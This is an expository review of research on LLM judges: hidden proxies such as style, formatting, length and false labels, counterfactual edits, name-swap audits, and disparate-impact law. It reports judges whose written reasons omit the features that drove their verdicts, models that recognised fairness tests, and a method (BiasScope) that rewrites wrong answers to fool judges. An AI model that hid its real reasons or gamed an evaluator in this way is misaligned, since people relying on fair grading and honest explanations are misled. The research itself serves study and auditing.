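Two judges may choose different winners because they see different qualities in the answers, which Cao and colleagues call perception, or because they weigh the same qualities differently, which they call prioritization. In their study, two judges who chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% when they chose the same winner. On one question about home workouts, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which answer was better. All 19 rated the second answer more specific, and the 18 whose judgments of insight were consistent all rated the first more insightful.

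The 85.9% figure depends heavily on which comparisons are counted. It excludes two small models that usually chose whichever answer came second. It also counts an attribute comparison only if each judge picked the same answer in both orders, which happened in about 22% of the comparisons where the judges disagreed on the winner. When each attribute was read only once, agreement on attributes where the judges disagreed on the winner fell to 69.5%. Across all pairs of answers, the judges agreed no more often on single readings of the attributes (76.5%) than on the overall winner (76.7%). The overall choices were not filtered for consistency because the judges made them in only one order.

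The judges also agreed least on some of the most important attributes. When two of the 21 judges chose different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy in 64.2% of the usable comparisons and on the correctness of the final answer in 66.0%. Some apparent differences in priorities may therefore be disagreements about facts.

The evidence that judges' priorities differ is stronger. Cao and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to each judge's choices, with one weight for every attribute. When they fitted it separately to two halves of the data, the weights for the same judge matched closely, with a corrected reliability of 0.911 to 0.986. Between judges, the weights correlated at only 0.609 on average. In a simulation where all the judges had identical true weights, the fitted weights correlated at 0.944, so estimation error can't explain the difference between judges. When every regression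 used the same majority reading of the attributes, the judges' weights still differed, with a correlation of 0.575.

Perception still matters. On average, the fitted models predicted 82.2% of a judge's choices. Giving every model the weights fitted to one judge, Qwen3.5-27B, lowered this to 79.9%, while giving every model that judge's attribute readings lowered it to 73.9%. The two substitutions are not equally large, so Cao and colleagues warn against using these drops to decide whether weights or perception matters more.

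Cao and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B, apparently the same model that Feuer and colleagues tested on Arena-Hard Auto, and predicted 82.4% of its choices. If each answer wins about half the time, that corresponds to an R² of roughly 0.42, far above the 0.10 to 0.29 that Feuer and colleagues found. The studies used different questions, scales and numbers of criteria, so at least some of the variance left unexplained on Arena-Hard Auto probably came from the test rather than the model.

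### What the weights reveal about possible proxies

Cao and colleagues' list is useful for finding proxies because it includes attributes that many rubrics never name, such as verbosity. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more verbose in 96.2% of the usable comparisons. But the weights judges gave verbosity varied 3.6 times as much as they would among judges with identical priorities, and judges differed over whether it counted for or against an answer.

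Formatting is a more suspicious case. In the regressions on shared readings, it had the largest positive weight for Mistral-Small-24B, ahead of empathy and strategy. For every other judge, the largest positive weight was on a more substantive attribute, such as correctness, strategy or meeting the task's constraints.

A separate test supports this reading of the Mistral weights. Cao and colleagues used pairs from the RM-Bench benchmark in which the better answer is plain and the worse one is longer and more heavily formatted. Mistral-Small-24B chose the better answer only 29.7% of the time, compared with 83.6% for Kimi-K3. Mistral was probably responding to presentation, although the pairs do not separate length from formatting, and Mistral ran with an extra default instruction that may have affected its choices.

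Two judges can agree on every measured attribute and still choose different winners. Cao and colleagues found that this happened in 14.5% of cases where the judges had at least 20 consistent attribute readings in common and agreed on all of them. When the minimum was 40 readings, the figure was 7.5%, which suggests that some of the disagreement came from attributes missing from the shorter lists. Different priorities, noise and qualities outside the 87 attributes could account for the rest.

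### Changing the weights from outside and through the rubric

Cao and colleagues then tried to make the judges follow a different standard. They kept each judge's attribute readings but fitted new weights on part of each dataset to predict that dataset's labels, which came from people, AI models or benchmark answers. On the remaining data, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved.

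Much of the gain came from one dataset, RM-Bench, where agreement rose from 65.05% to 94.44%. Without it, the average gain was 3.99 percentage points instead of 5.49. The better answer in the RM-Bench pairs was nearly always the plainer one, so the regression could learn to prefer plainness. It gained accuracy by using style as a stand-in for quality, which would fail wherever good answers are long. Better agreement with a set of labels can therefore mean that the new weights reward a proxy.

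Reweighting also needs few examples. With 256 labelled pairs from each dataset, it beat fine-tuning, which changes the model itself, on all four judges that Cao and colleagues tested. With all the labels, fine-tuning did better on three of the four. The researchers suggest that a single set of weights per dataset may be too rigid, because the weights can't change with the question.

The most relevant test for rubric writers compared reweighting with a rubric. For each judge and dataset, Cao and colleagues found the six attributes with the largest target weights. In the rubric version, they named these six as criteria in the judge's prompt, and in the reweighting version, they combined the judge's existing readings of them using fitted weights. They also measured how closely the judge's weights matched the target, on a scale where 100 means identical proportions.

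| Judge | Agreement with labels: original prompt | Agreement: rubric naming six criteria | Agreement: fitted weights on the same six | Match with target weights, before and after the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.79% | 66.83% | 68.58% | 58.9 → 54.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.74% | 68.14% | 70.94% | 60.5 → 74.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.79% | 73.33% | 73.26% | 51.2 → 71.5 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.91% | 68.07% | 70.69% | 69.9 → 71.9 |

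Naming the criteria improved agreement for every judge but gave no direct control over the weights. Qwen3.5-4B's weights moved further from the target even as its agreement improved, and Llama-4-Scout's barely moved. The original attribute readings also predicted all four judges' choices less well, perhaps because the rubric changed how the judges read the attributes. Cao and colleagues could not check this because they did not collect new readings under the rubric.

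The experiment's rubric named criteria but left the judge to balance them, so the experiment did not test whether a judge would follow written weights. Combining the scores outside the judge means the judge does not have to apply weights at all. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) has a language model compare the importance of each pair of criteria, corrects inconsistent answers and calculates a weight for each criterion. These weights predicted preferences more accurately than equal weights, by up to 5.79%. People can inspect such weights before scoring starts, although the priorities still come from a model.

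### Searching for features that nobody has named

A regression can test only the features a researcher thinks to include. Automated concept discovery looks for others in the texts. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith applied it to 27,734 pairs of chatbot answers, after removing questions with an objectively correct answer so that accuracy would not dominate the verdicts. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judged the pairs, using a generic prompt to choose the better answer.

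The method first turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content and style. It then subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's to represent how the two differ. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to compress these differences into 32 features and reconstruct them from those features. It can use only about four features for each pair, which encourages each feature to represent one recognisable difference, such as one answer refusing while the other replies in full.

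The features start out unlabeled, so Wedgwood and colleagues showed GPT-5.1 the five pairs in which a feature was strongest and had it propose a description. A second model then used that description to predict the feature's direction in 100 other pairs. The researchers called a feature interpretable if the predictions passed a statistical test, and 18 of the 32 features qualified. Principal component analysis, an older method, produced only 4 interpretable features.

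All 32 features together predicted the judges' choices only modestly, with an AUC of 0.61 for GPT-5.1, 0.65 for Claude and 0.66 for Gemini. AUC is the probability that the prediction ranks a random pair in which the judge chose the first answer above a random pair in which it chose the second, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Features from a neural network trained directly on the judges' verdicts reached 0.81 to 0.84, but at most 6 of the network's 32 features were interpretable.

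Some of the gap in AUC may reflect nameable qualities whose importance depends on the question, so the gap alone doesn't show that unnamed features drive most verdicts. The trained network also received the question, while the sparse autoencoder received only the difference between the answers. If a judge prefers detail in technical advice and brevity in small talk, the trained network can learn both preferences, but a regression on answer differences alone would find neither. Some verdicts also depended on the order of the answers, which no feature of the answers could explain. Claude chose the second answer 61.2% of the time, even though the order was random.

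The clearest finding about length and formality comes from a smaller test on academic advice from Reddit, with GPT-5.1 as the only judge. Many of the features in that test represented wordiness or formality. Reddit users generally preferred shorter, more informal comments, while GPT-5.1 favoured longer, more formal ones. Across the academic and legal Reddit advice tested, the model and the users agreed on only about 30% of pairs. This is well below the 50% expected by chance, so the model usually picked the comment that users had not preferred.

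This makes length and formality good candidates for hidden proxies. It doesn't prove that they are proxies, because the prompt listed no criteria to compare them with, and longer advice may be more helpful. The study controlled for the difference in word count when measuring each feature's effect, but it didn't control for helpfulness.

In the same study, GPT-5.1 preferred answers from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did. In about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 chose the OpenAI answer and people did not, the feature for fulfilling or refusing harmful requests was active. Wedgwood and colleagues think this probably explains some of the gap. A judge that prefers safe answers would favour a cautious company's models even if it had no preference for the company, so the correlation alone is not enough to establish favouritism.

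Another approach starts from the judge's own words. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) prompt a model to describe how two texts differ, group the differences it describes into features, and estimate a score for each text on each feature. The features have readable names from the start. On 200 artificial cover letters, the method recovered all the features that they had planted, but these were easier to separate than the features of real letters because they were almost unrelated to one another and only weakly related to length. Because the method relies on the differences the model describes, it would also miss a sign of social background that affects the model's scores but never appears in its comparisons.

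### Why a good fit can hide a proxy

A high R² does not guarantee that a judge uses only its stated criteria. Suppose a judge gives every polished scholarship essay an extra half point on each of four criteria (purpose, perseverance, service and clarity), then combines the scores exactly as the rubric specifies. The overall score also rises by half a point. The regression recovers the correct weights, R² is 1, and polish gets a weight of zero if added as a fifth variable. The criterion scores are contaminated controls, meaning the proxy influenced them before the regression began.

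Criterion scores from human graders avoid this problem if the graders don't share the judge's bias, but they can create a false alarm. In a hypothetical example, a judge scores essays on argument alone. Argument quality has a correlation of 0.6 with length, and 20% of the variation in the human scores for argument is error. A regression of the judge's scores on the human scores and length would give length a weight of 0.17 (in standard deviations), although the judge never used it. Length gets this weight because it carries information about argument quality that the human scores lack.

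Confounding between attributes is a smaller problem when researchers create the texts themselves. For *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) built 10,800 freelancer profiles covering every combination of levels of skill, experience, reputation, price and other attributes. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rated each profile against 16 project descriptions. Because the attributes varied independently, the regression weight for experience, for instance, did not include the effect of reputation. Each weight therefore estimated the attribute's average causal effect on the rating.

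The profile attributes explained 90% of the variation in the ratings. Randomness contributed very little, since only 2.48% of the profile–project combinations received different ratings over three runs. Most of the unexplained 10% must therefore come from the project descriptions or from the way attributes combine. Real applications would not allow this deduction, because real applicants also differ in many unrecorded ways. But the artificial profiles all followed one template, so the experiment could not have found a proxy in the applicants' writing style.

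## Experiments that change one feature and hold the rest fixed

A researcher who suspects that writing style affects a judge's scores can write the same essay in two styles and have the judge score both. If the versions are equally good on every stated criterion, a consistent gap between their scores must come from the style. This change is called a counterfactual edit because it shows what score the text would have received with one feature altered. A regression on existing essays needs good measurements of everything else that differs between them, which a clean edit makes unnecessary because it changes only one feature.

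### How a paired edit works

In the formula given earlier, the two versions have the same values of C and different values of Z. Subtracting one score from the other removes the criteria:

S₁ − S₀ = g(Z₁ − Z₀) + (e₁ − e₀)

What remains is the feature's weight times the change in the feature, plus random error that averages out over many pairs.

TradeoffBench showed that the order in which a judge sees two texts can also affect its verdict, so researchers show the judge each pair twice, once in each order. Suppose a judge picks the polished version 80% of the time when it comes first and 60% of the time when it comes second. The average is 70%, and position moves the rate 10 points above or below it. A researcher who tested only with the polished version first would have overestimated the effect of polish.

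Answer order still affects the verdicts of some recent models. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 21 judge models compare pairs of chatbot answers in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro split its choices almost evenly between the first and second positions. GPT-5.4 was 8.3 percentage points from an even split, and the small model Qwen 3 8B was 19.2 points from one. Qwen 3 8B also gave nearly the same verdicts every time it judged the same pairs, so repeating the test without swapping the answers would not have exposed the problem.

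A judge can change many verdicts when the answers swap places without strongly favoring either position, because the changes may cancel out. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts after a swap. On a different set of questions, Norman and colleagues found that the same model was only 2 points away from an even split.

The edit must also leave the stated criteria unchanged, which is hard to ensure. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested whether judges notice when a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. As a control, they asked a language model to lengthen sentences without changing their claims. The model added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. People read a first batch of 46 padded sentences, and for 67.4% of the sentences, a majority of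 readers thought the padding had changed the strength of the claim. A filter for such phrases cut this to 10.9%, but the readers still disagreed too often about the remaining additions, so the researchers dropped the padding test. Without human readers, they would have mistaken some of the judges' correct reactions to changed claims for a length bias.

Passing a test of irrelevant edits is not enough either, since a judge that gave every text the same score would pass it. Chen and colleagues therefore also made small edits that changed the claim. Their seven judges kept the same verdict after 94.5% of the edits to format, formality and word order, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits to the claim. So a judge that seems indifferent to style may just be insensitive to small edits of any kind. Strengthening a quantifier, for example from "in this basin" to "in all basins", changed the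 verdict 44.5% of the time, while removing a hedge such as "may" changed it only 21.0% of the time.

### False labels

The cleanest edits change only what the judge is told about the text. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six judges 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. Below each pair they added a false label for each text, such as a writing date of 2025 for the first and 1950 for the second. Then they swapped the labels without moving the texts. They tested six families of labels: source, date, and the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education.

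They report two measures, the verdict shift rate and the cue acknowledgment rate. The verdict shift rate is calculated as a difference between two percentages, although it is meant to be the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped. The full figures in an earlier paper, *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), show this calculation. GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72% of factual pairs when that answer had the 2025 label and in 42% when it had the 1950 label, a shift of 30 points. Changes in opposite directions cancel out, so the share of verdicts that changed may be higher. The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of the judge's written reasons that mention the label.

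| Judge | Texts | Shift towards the 2025 label (points) | Reasons that mention the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Factual answers | 30 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | Factual answers | 37 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Factual answers | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | Factual answers | 32 | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Stories | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Stories | 29 | 5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Stories | 9 | 1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | 71 | 0% |

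A date is arguably relevant to a factual answer, because an explanation from 1950 may be outdated, but it is much harder to defend as a reason to prefer one story to another. Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts on stories are therefore the clearest case of a hidden proxy in the table. The date shifted those verdicts by 71 points but never appeared in the reasons given for them.

The acknowledgment rate is easy to misread because it covers all the reasons, including those for verdicts the date didn't affect. If the date decides about 30% of a judge's verdicts, even a fully transparent judge might mention it in only about 30% of its reasons. By that standard, Gemma and Qwen were transparent about the date when they judged factual answers but not when they judged stories, and being transparent didn't make them less sensitive to it.

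Mentioning a label does not prove that the judge used it. For factual answers, 46% of Qwen's reasons mentioned the author's ethnicity, but swapping the ethnicity labels shifted its verdicts by only 3 points. Gender labels shifted verdicts by between −6 and +4 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance with 100 pairs. Education labels had some of the largest effects. Qwen's verdicts on stories shifted by 74 points towards authors labelled as educated, and 13% of its reasons mentioned education.

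The prompt may partly explain why the judges' reasons omit the feature. It required each judge to choose first and then give a short reason, so the reason could not have shaped the choice. The six judges are also older models, so their results are a poor guide to how current models would behave.

### Whether the reasons name the real cause

A model's stated reason is unfaithful if it leaves out or misstates what drove the decision. A stronger test of faithfulness lets the model reason in writing before it decides. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, using yes-or-no decisions about job, loan and university applicants.

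Their method also finds features to test automatically. A language model reads 30 applications for a task and suggests features that might influence a decision. For each feature, it writes two versions of every application, one that makes the feature prominent and one that removes or reverses it. The researchers then examine the applications where the decision changed. They report a hidden influence if the changes run mostly in one direction and the reasoning cites the feature as grounds for the decision in at most 30% of these cases.

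In one example, one sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision on a loan. The model treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version, but said in the other that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. Two Gemma models approved formally written loan applications 3.3 and 4.4 points more often than informal ones, also mostly without citing formality. In university admissions, three models favoured women by up to 6 points, and four favoured applicants from ethnic minorities by similar amounts.

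These effects are far smaller than the shifts from false labels, and about a third of them have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. The edits are also imperfect. An automatic quality check discarded 42% of the suggested features because the two versions differed in more than the intended way, and some flawed pairs probably passed the check.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested the method by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalize certain features, either secretly or openly. The method detected 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly set aside all 40 open ones.

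But the method can miss an influential feature when a model writes that the feature is irrelevant, because it counts the denial as a mention and may drop the feature from the list. Grok 4.1 Fast often wrote such denials in loan decisions, noting an applicant's likely background and dismissing it as "irrelevant to financial underwriting". Grok mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, while GPT-4.1 mentioned it in 6%. Grok therefore has few hidden influences by this definition, although its decisions may still depend on features it describes as irrelevant.

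In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) found that false authorship labels substantially changed the explanations given by five small open models, even where the verdict stayed the same. The models judged pairs of summaries with the same content, labelled with who or what had supposedly written them. After seeing the true labels, the models changed between 76% and 85% of their verdicts. Some of those reversals may be a response to being corrected, since two equal summaries give a model little basis for keeping its verdict. The study reports no confidence intervals, but its results give little reason to trust explanations from small judges.

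### Writing style, layout and length

Unlike labels, which are rare in real grading, style is present in every essay. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote correct answers to 20 mathematics questions, 20 programming tasks and 20 essay questions. They then rewrote each answer three times, once with grammar errors, once in informal language and once with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. One informal mathematics answer explained that "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides". Two open models scored all the versions from 1 to 10 and were told to judge only the content and not to penalize grammar, style or informal language.

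| Change to the essay | Points lost, Llama 3.3 70B | Effect size (d) | Points lost, Qwen 2.5 72B | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 4.25 | 1.20 | 2.29 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 2.92 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 1.19 | 0.30 | 0.64 |

All six essay penalties were statistically significant. In mathematics, the only significant penalty was Qwen's 0.40-point deduction for non-native phrasing (d = 0.59). None of the programming penalties was significant, and the clearest was 0.15 points (d = 0.26).

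The effect size d is the average loss divided by the spread of the losses. A d of 4.25 is extremely large by the usual standards, but it mainly shows that the penalty was consistent, since nearly every informal essay lost about two points. This d does not measure how large the penalty was relative to the differences in quality between ordinary essays.

Jadhav and colleagues attribute the difference between subjects to how subjective the grading is. A model can check that x = 4 whatever the wording, but it has to form an impression of an argument. This is plausible, though the mathematics scores were so close to the maximum that they varied little. The edits may also have damaged the essays more than the mathematics answers. Slang can make the steps of an argument less clear, and no independent readers checked whether the rewritten essays were argued as well as the originals.

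The study correctly concludes that instructions fail to remove the bias. But the researchers didn't run the same test without the instructions, so the instructions may still have reduced the penalties. The result matters for holistic rubrics because the prompt explicitly excluded style, so any penalty for style reflected a proxy criterion that the rubric didn't allow.

Layout can matter as much as wording. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, a simple code for headings, bold text and lists. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred markdown minus the share in which it preferred prose. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

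Preferring markdown would be reasonable if it were easier to read, so Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while every AI judge except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. The sample is small, but readability alone is unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

Soumik also tested length by expanding answers to almost three times their original length without adding substance. Llama (0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.24) preferred the longer version. GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one. All five usually recognised when a longer answer was better because the shorter one had been cut off, so the Claude and GPT-4o results don't reflect a simple dislike of length. Stronger judges seem to resist padding better. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*,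 the bias towards answers with a stock piece of padding was 0.547 for the small Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for MiniMax's models.

### Editing the rubric instead of the text

A researcher can also keep the essay fixed and edit the rubric. For example, they can reverse the numbers on a six-point scale, so that 1 means the best work and 6 the worst, while keeping the description of each level the same. A judge that follows the descriptions should give each essay 7 minus its old score, so a 5 becomes a 2. If it keeps giving high numbers to good essays, it is relying on the usual meaning of the numbers instead of the rubric's text.

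Scale reversal tests whether the judge reads the level descriptions. It can't reveal most proxies in the essay, because a judge that mistakes length for quality would give a long essay a 5 on the original scale and a 2 on the reversed one, as an unbiased judge would for a good essay.

Adding criteria to a prompt is another edit of this kind, and it doesn't always help. When Tapwal and colleagues padded one of two equal summaries, verdicts shifted towards the padded one by 4 to 11 points with an ordinary prompt. They shifted by 9 to 14 points with a prompt that named accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency as criteria, even though conciseness should have counted against padding. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the judges had called most of the unpadded pairs ties with the criteria and almost none with the ordinary prompt, so padding had more ties to break when the criteria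 were included.

### Changing only the applicant's name

Researchers have long tested how employers treat job applicants by sending out identical applications under different names. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) ran such a test on five recent models: Kimi K3, Qwen3.5-397B, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran wanted to know whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage.

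The researchers combined each of 12 profiles per field with 40 names chosen to signal race and gender. Across 40,726 requests, the models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked applications in groups of four. The researchers planned 36 main comparisons, one for each combination of three fields, four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants) and three formats. Testing 36 comparisons at the usual 5% level would produce about two false alarms by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests.

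None of the 36 comparisons was statistically significant after the correction, and the reversal did not appear. In hiring decisions, Black applicants' success rate was 0.2 percentage points lower than White applicants' (95% interval for the difference, −0.5 to +0.2). Black names received slightly higher ratings in hiring (0.047 points on the five-point scale) and lending (0.045 points), but neither difference was significant after the correction.

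Finding no disparity means little unless the test could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings and ran the same analysis. It estimated a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but could not distinguish either from zero. The disputed gaps are about this small, since the largest ranking penalty in the charitable-aid study was 0.067 ranks.

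The researchers then collected more hiring rankings, which ruled out a penalty for Black applicants larger than 0.052 ranks. A penalty as large as the one found for charitable aid remains possible in lending and triage. The yes-or-no results are also limited because each field had only 12 profiles, and few of them may have been close enough to the borderline for a name to change the decision.

The order of the applications had a clearer effect than the names. The application listed first gained 0.11 ranks (interval 0.03 to 0.18). In standardized units, this is about twice the largest demographic effect on rankings, although the difference between the two is uncertain.

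The models also recognised the test when it was obvious. Some groups of four contained the same profile under four names, and the models ranked all the applications in these groups as equal. When Vohra and Ravikiran later showed the models these requests and asked what they were for, the models identified 89% of them as tests of fairness or bias in their own words, and 100% when given that option in a multiple-choice question. The models also gave ties to every group that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties aren't clear evidence that they were hiding their preferences. Equal ranks are the correct answer for identical profiles, so those ties can't be used to infer how the models would treat applicants who differ.

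The researchers disguised the test by mixing names with profiles of different quality. When the models described the groups in their own words, they called only 2% of them fairness tests. With a multiple-choice question, they chose that description for 70% of the groups, but also for 74% of similar groups with no racial contrast, because the question itself suggested the answer.

One of their own checks shows how easily an experiment can fail to hold the other features fixed. When they reworded the instructions, Black applicants seemed to do much worse. This happened because the schedule that matched names to profiles had given Black names to weaker applications. Under the original wording, those applications averaged 2.96, while the ones with White names averaged 3.39. Once the two groups had the same applications, the effect disappeared.

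### Why names cannot clear style or dialect

A name swap holds the wording fixed, so it can't detect a penalty for wording. Suppose a judge takes 1.35 points off any essay with non-native phrasing, as Llama did in the grading experiment. If a researcher puts different names on the same essay, every version loses the same 1.35 points and the judge looks fair. The penalty would still fall mostly on people who learned English as a second language.

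A name is also easy for a model to detect and disregard, whereas dialect runs through the whole text and can look like poor writing. Vohra and Ravikiran cite earlier research in which models responded more favorably when someone's race was stated explicitly than when it was conveyed indirectly, and they caution that their results may not extend to dialect. Because the models returned only numbers, the study could not test whether written reasons conceal anything.

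### Letting a model find the suspects

All these experiments depend on someone suspecting the right feature. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that automates the search by studying a judge's mistakes. The method starts with pairs of answers in which one is known to be better, and a list of seven known biases, such as a preference for longer answers. A second model, called the teacher, rewrites the worse answer to appeal to one of these biases while trying to keep it wrong. When the judge prefers the rewritten answer, it has to explain its choice and then elaborate on that explanation. The teacher reads the explanations and proposes new biases that might account for the mistakes.

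The method then tests each proposed bias on JudgeBench, a set of about 620 pairs with objectively correct verdicts. The teacher rewrites the wrong answers to exploit the bias, and the method keeps the proposal if the judge's error rate rises. Confirmed biases join the list for the next round, and the process runs for up to four rounds. It found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small and medium-sized judges, including preferences for novel information and for answers that match the source text word for word. On average, the rewritten answers raised the judges' error rates by 6.9 percentage points.

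The biases BiasScope reports are better treated as candidates than as findings. It confirms a bias if the error rate rises at all, even by a single mistake, so some proposals must pass by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues instead require statistical significance after correcting for the number of features tested. BiasScope also uses the judge's explanations to suggest new biases, although such explanations often leave out the real cause. Its later test partly makes up for this because it relies only on the judge's verdicts.

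On another benchmark, the rewriting raised Llama 3.1 8B's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but it also made the wrong answers about a third longer. When Lai and colleagues cut the answers back to roughly their original length, the error rate fell to 27.9%, which eliminated most of the increase. They conclude that length is not the main cause because some of the increase remains. But the cut may have removed the biased content along with the extra words, so the check doesn't settle how much length contributed. Before relying on a bias from the list, a researcher would need to retest it with edits of equal length.

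### From artificial edits to natural texts

An edit that changes only one feature can establish that the feature affects a judge's scores, at least for the texts and prompt tested. How much the feature matters in natural essays also depends on how common it is. Suppose that 5% of the essays from one school and 1% of those from another are as informal as the rewritten essays in the grading experiment. A penalty of 1.90 points would create a gap of only about 0.08 points (0.04 × 1.90) between the schools' average scores, although the few students affected would each lose nearly two points.

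Tests of length bias can give different results on edited and natural texts. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly preferred Soumik's expanded answers. But when Norman and colleagues correlated verdicts with differences in length between ordinary chatbot answers, they found correlations of 0.001 for Llama and 0.003 for Gemini, and none above 0.011 for any of their 21 judges. Both results can hold because longer answers in natural pairs may contain less padding than the artificially expanded ones, or may be worse in ways that cancel out a preference for length. The low correlations therefore don't rule out a length bias in these judges, and the results on edited answers don't prove that such a bias distorts ordinary rankings.

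Edits can also produce texts that hardly anyone would write. The loan application that mentioned religion combined a Hispanic name with a Hindu affiliation, and a judge may react to an unlikely combination as well as to the feature being studied. In natural writing, features occur together. A student who writes informally may also use simpler words, shorter sentences and different examples, and a judge might ignore each of these alone but give a lower grade when they are combined.

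Some signs of social background can't be edited without also changing the evidence for a stated criterion. One scholarship applicant may show perseverance by practising for a youth orchestra, and another by working evening shifts in a shop. A researcher who replaces the orchestra with the shop to change a sign of wealth would first have to decide that the two activities show equal perseverance. For features like these, researchers also need to compare the scores of real essays by applicants from different backgrounds.

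## Score gaps between groups and the legal test of disparate impact

Anyone who has real applicants' scores and knows each applicant's group can compare the groups' average scores without editing essays or having access to the model. A gap is hard to interpret because it can come from a hidden proxy, a stated criterion or a real difference in the work. American employment law has dealt with this problem for more than fifty years through the doctrine of disparate impact, whose test separates questions that matter for any AI grader.

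### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race, sex, religion or national origin. Disparate impact is an unjustified adverse effect of a rule or practice on a protected group, whatever the intention. An employer that tells an LLM judge to mark down applicants with foreign names commits disparate treatment. If the employer asks only for clear writing, and the judge takes points off for harmless non-native phrasing, the same applicants may suffer an unintended disparate impact.

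The disparate impact doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2019) recounts that the company had required a high-school diploma for promotion since 1955, which shut out most Black employees. It later added a general intelligence test. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the company because neither requirement had much to do with doing the job well. It held that Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, reaches practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Everyone knew about Duke Power's diploma rule, but a proxy inside a holistic score can have the same effect without anyone knowing that it exists.

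In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court extended disparate impact from tests and diploma requirements to subjective judgment. Clara Watson, a Black bank employee, applied for four promotions, and the bank chose a white candidate each time. It had no formal criteria and relied on its supervisors' judgment. The Court reasoned that if such decisions were exempt, an employer could avoid *Griggs* by adding an interview to a test and calling the result a matter of judgment. An employer therefore can't avoid the doctrine by letting an LLM judge decide how to weigh the criteria.

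### The three steps

Congress wrote the disparate-impact test into Title VII in 1991. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department Office of Legal Counsel opinion hostile to the doctrine, sets out the steps of the test.

| Step | Who must prove it | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse effect | Applicant | A particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group. |
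| Business necessity | Employer | The practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity. |
| Less discriminatory alternative | Applicant | The employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller impact. |

Suppose a company hires repair technicians and has an LLM judge give each applicant's written answers one overall score. Rejected applicants must first show that the judge shortlists far fewer people of one national origin. The company must then show that the score is related to the work, for example by showing that technicians with higher scores repair machines better. If it succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that a score for technical content alone predicts repair work equally well and narrows the gap, and that the company refuses to use it.

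The second step matters most in practice. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court required employers only to produce evidence of a business reason, and left applicants to prove that the reason was inadequate. Congress reversed this in 1991, so the employer must now prove its justification. But Congress kept the *Wards Cove* requirement that applicants identify the specific practice that caused the gap, so they cannot rely only on a difference in the make-up of the workforce.

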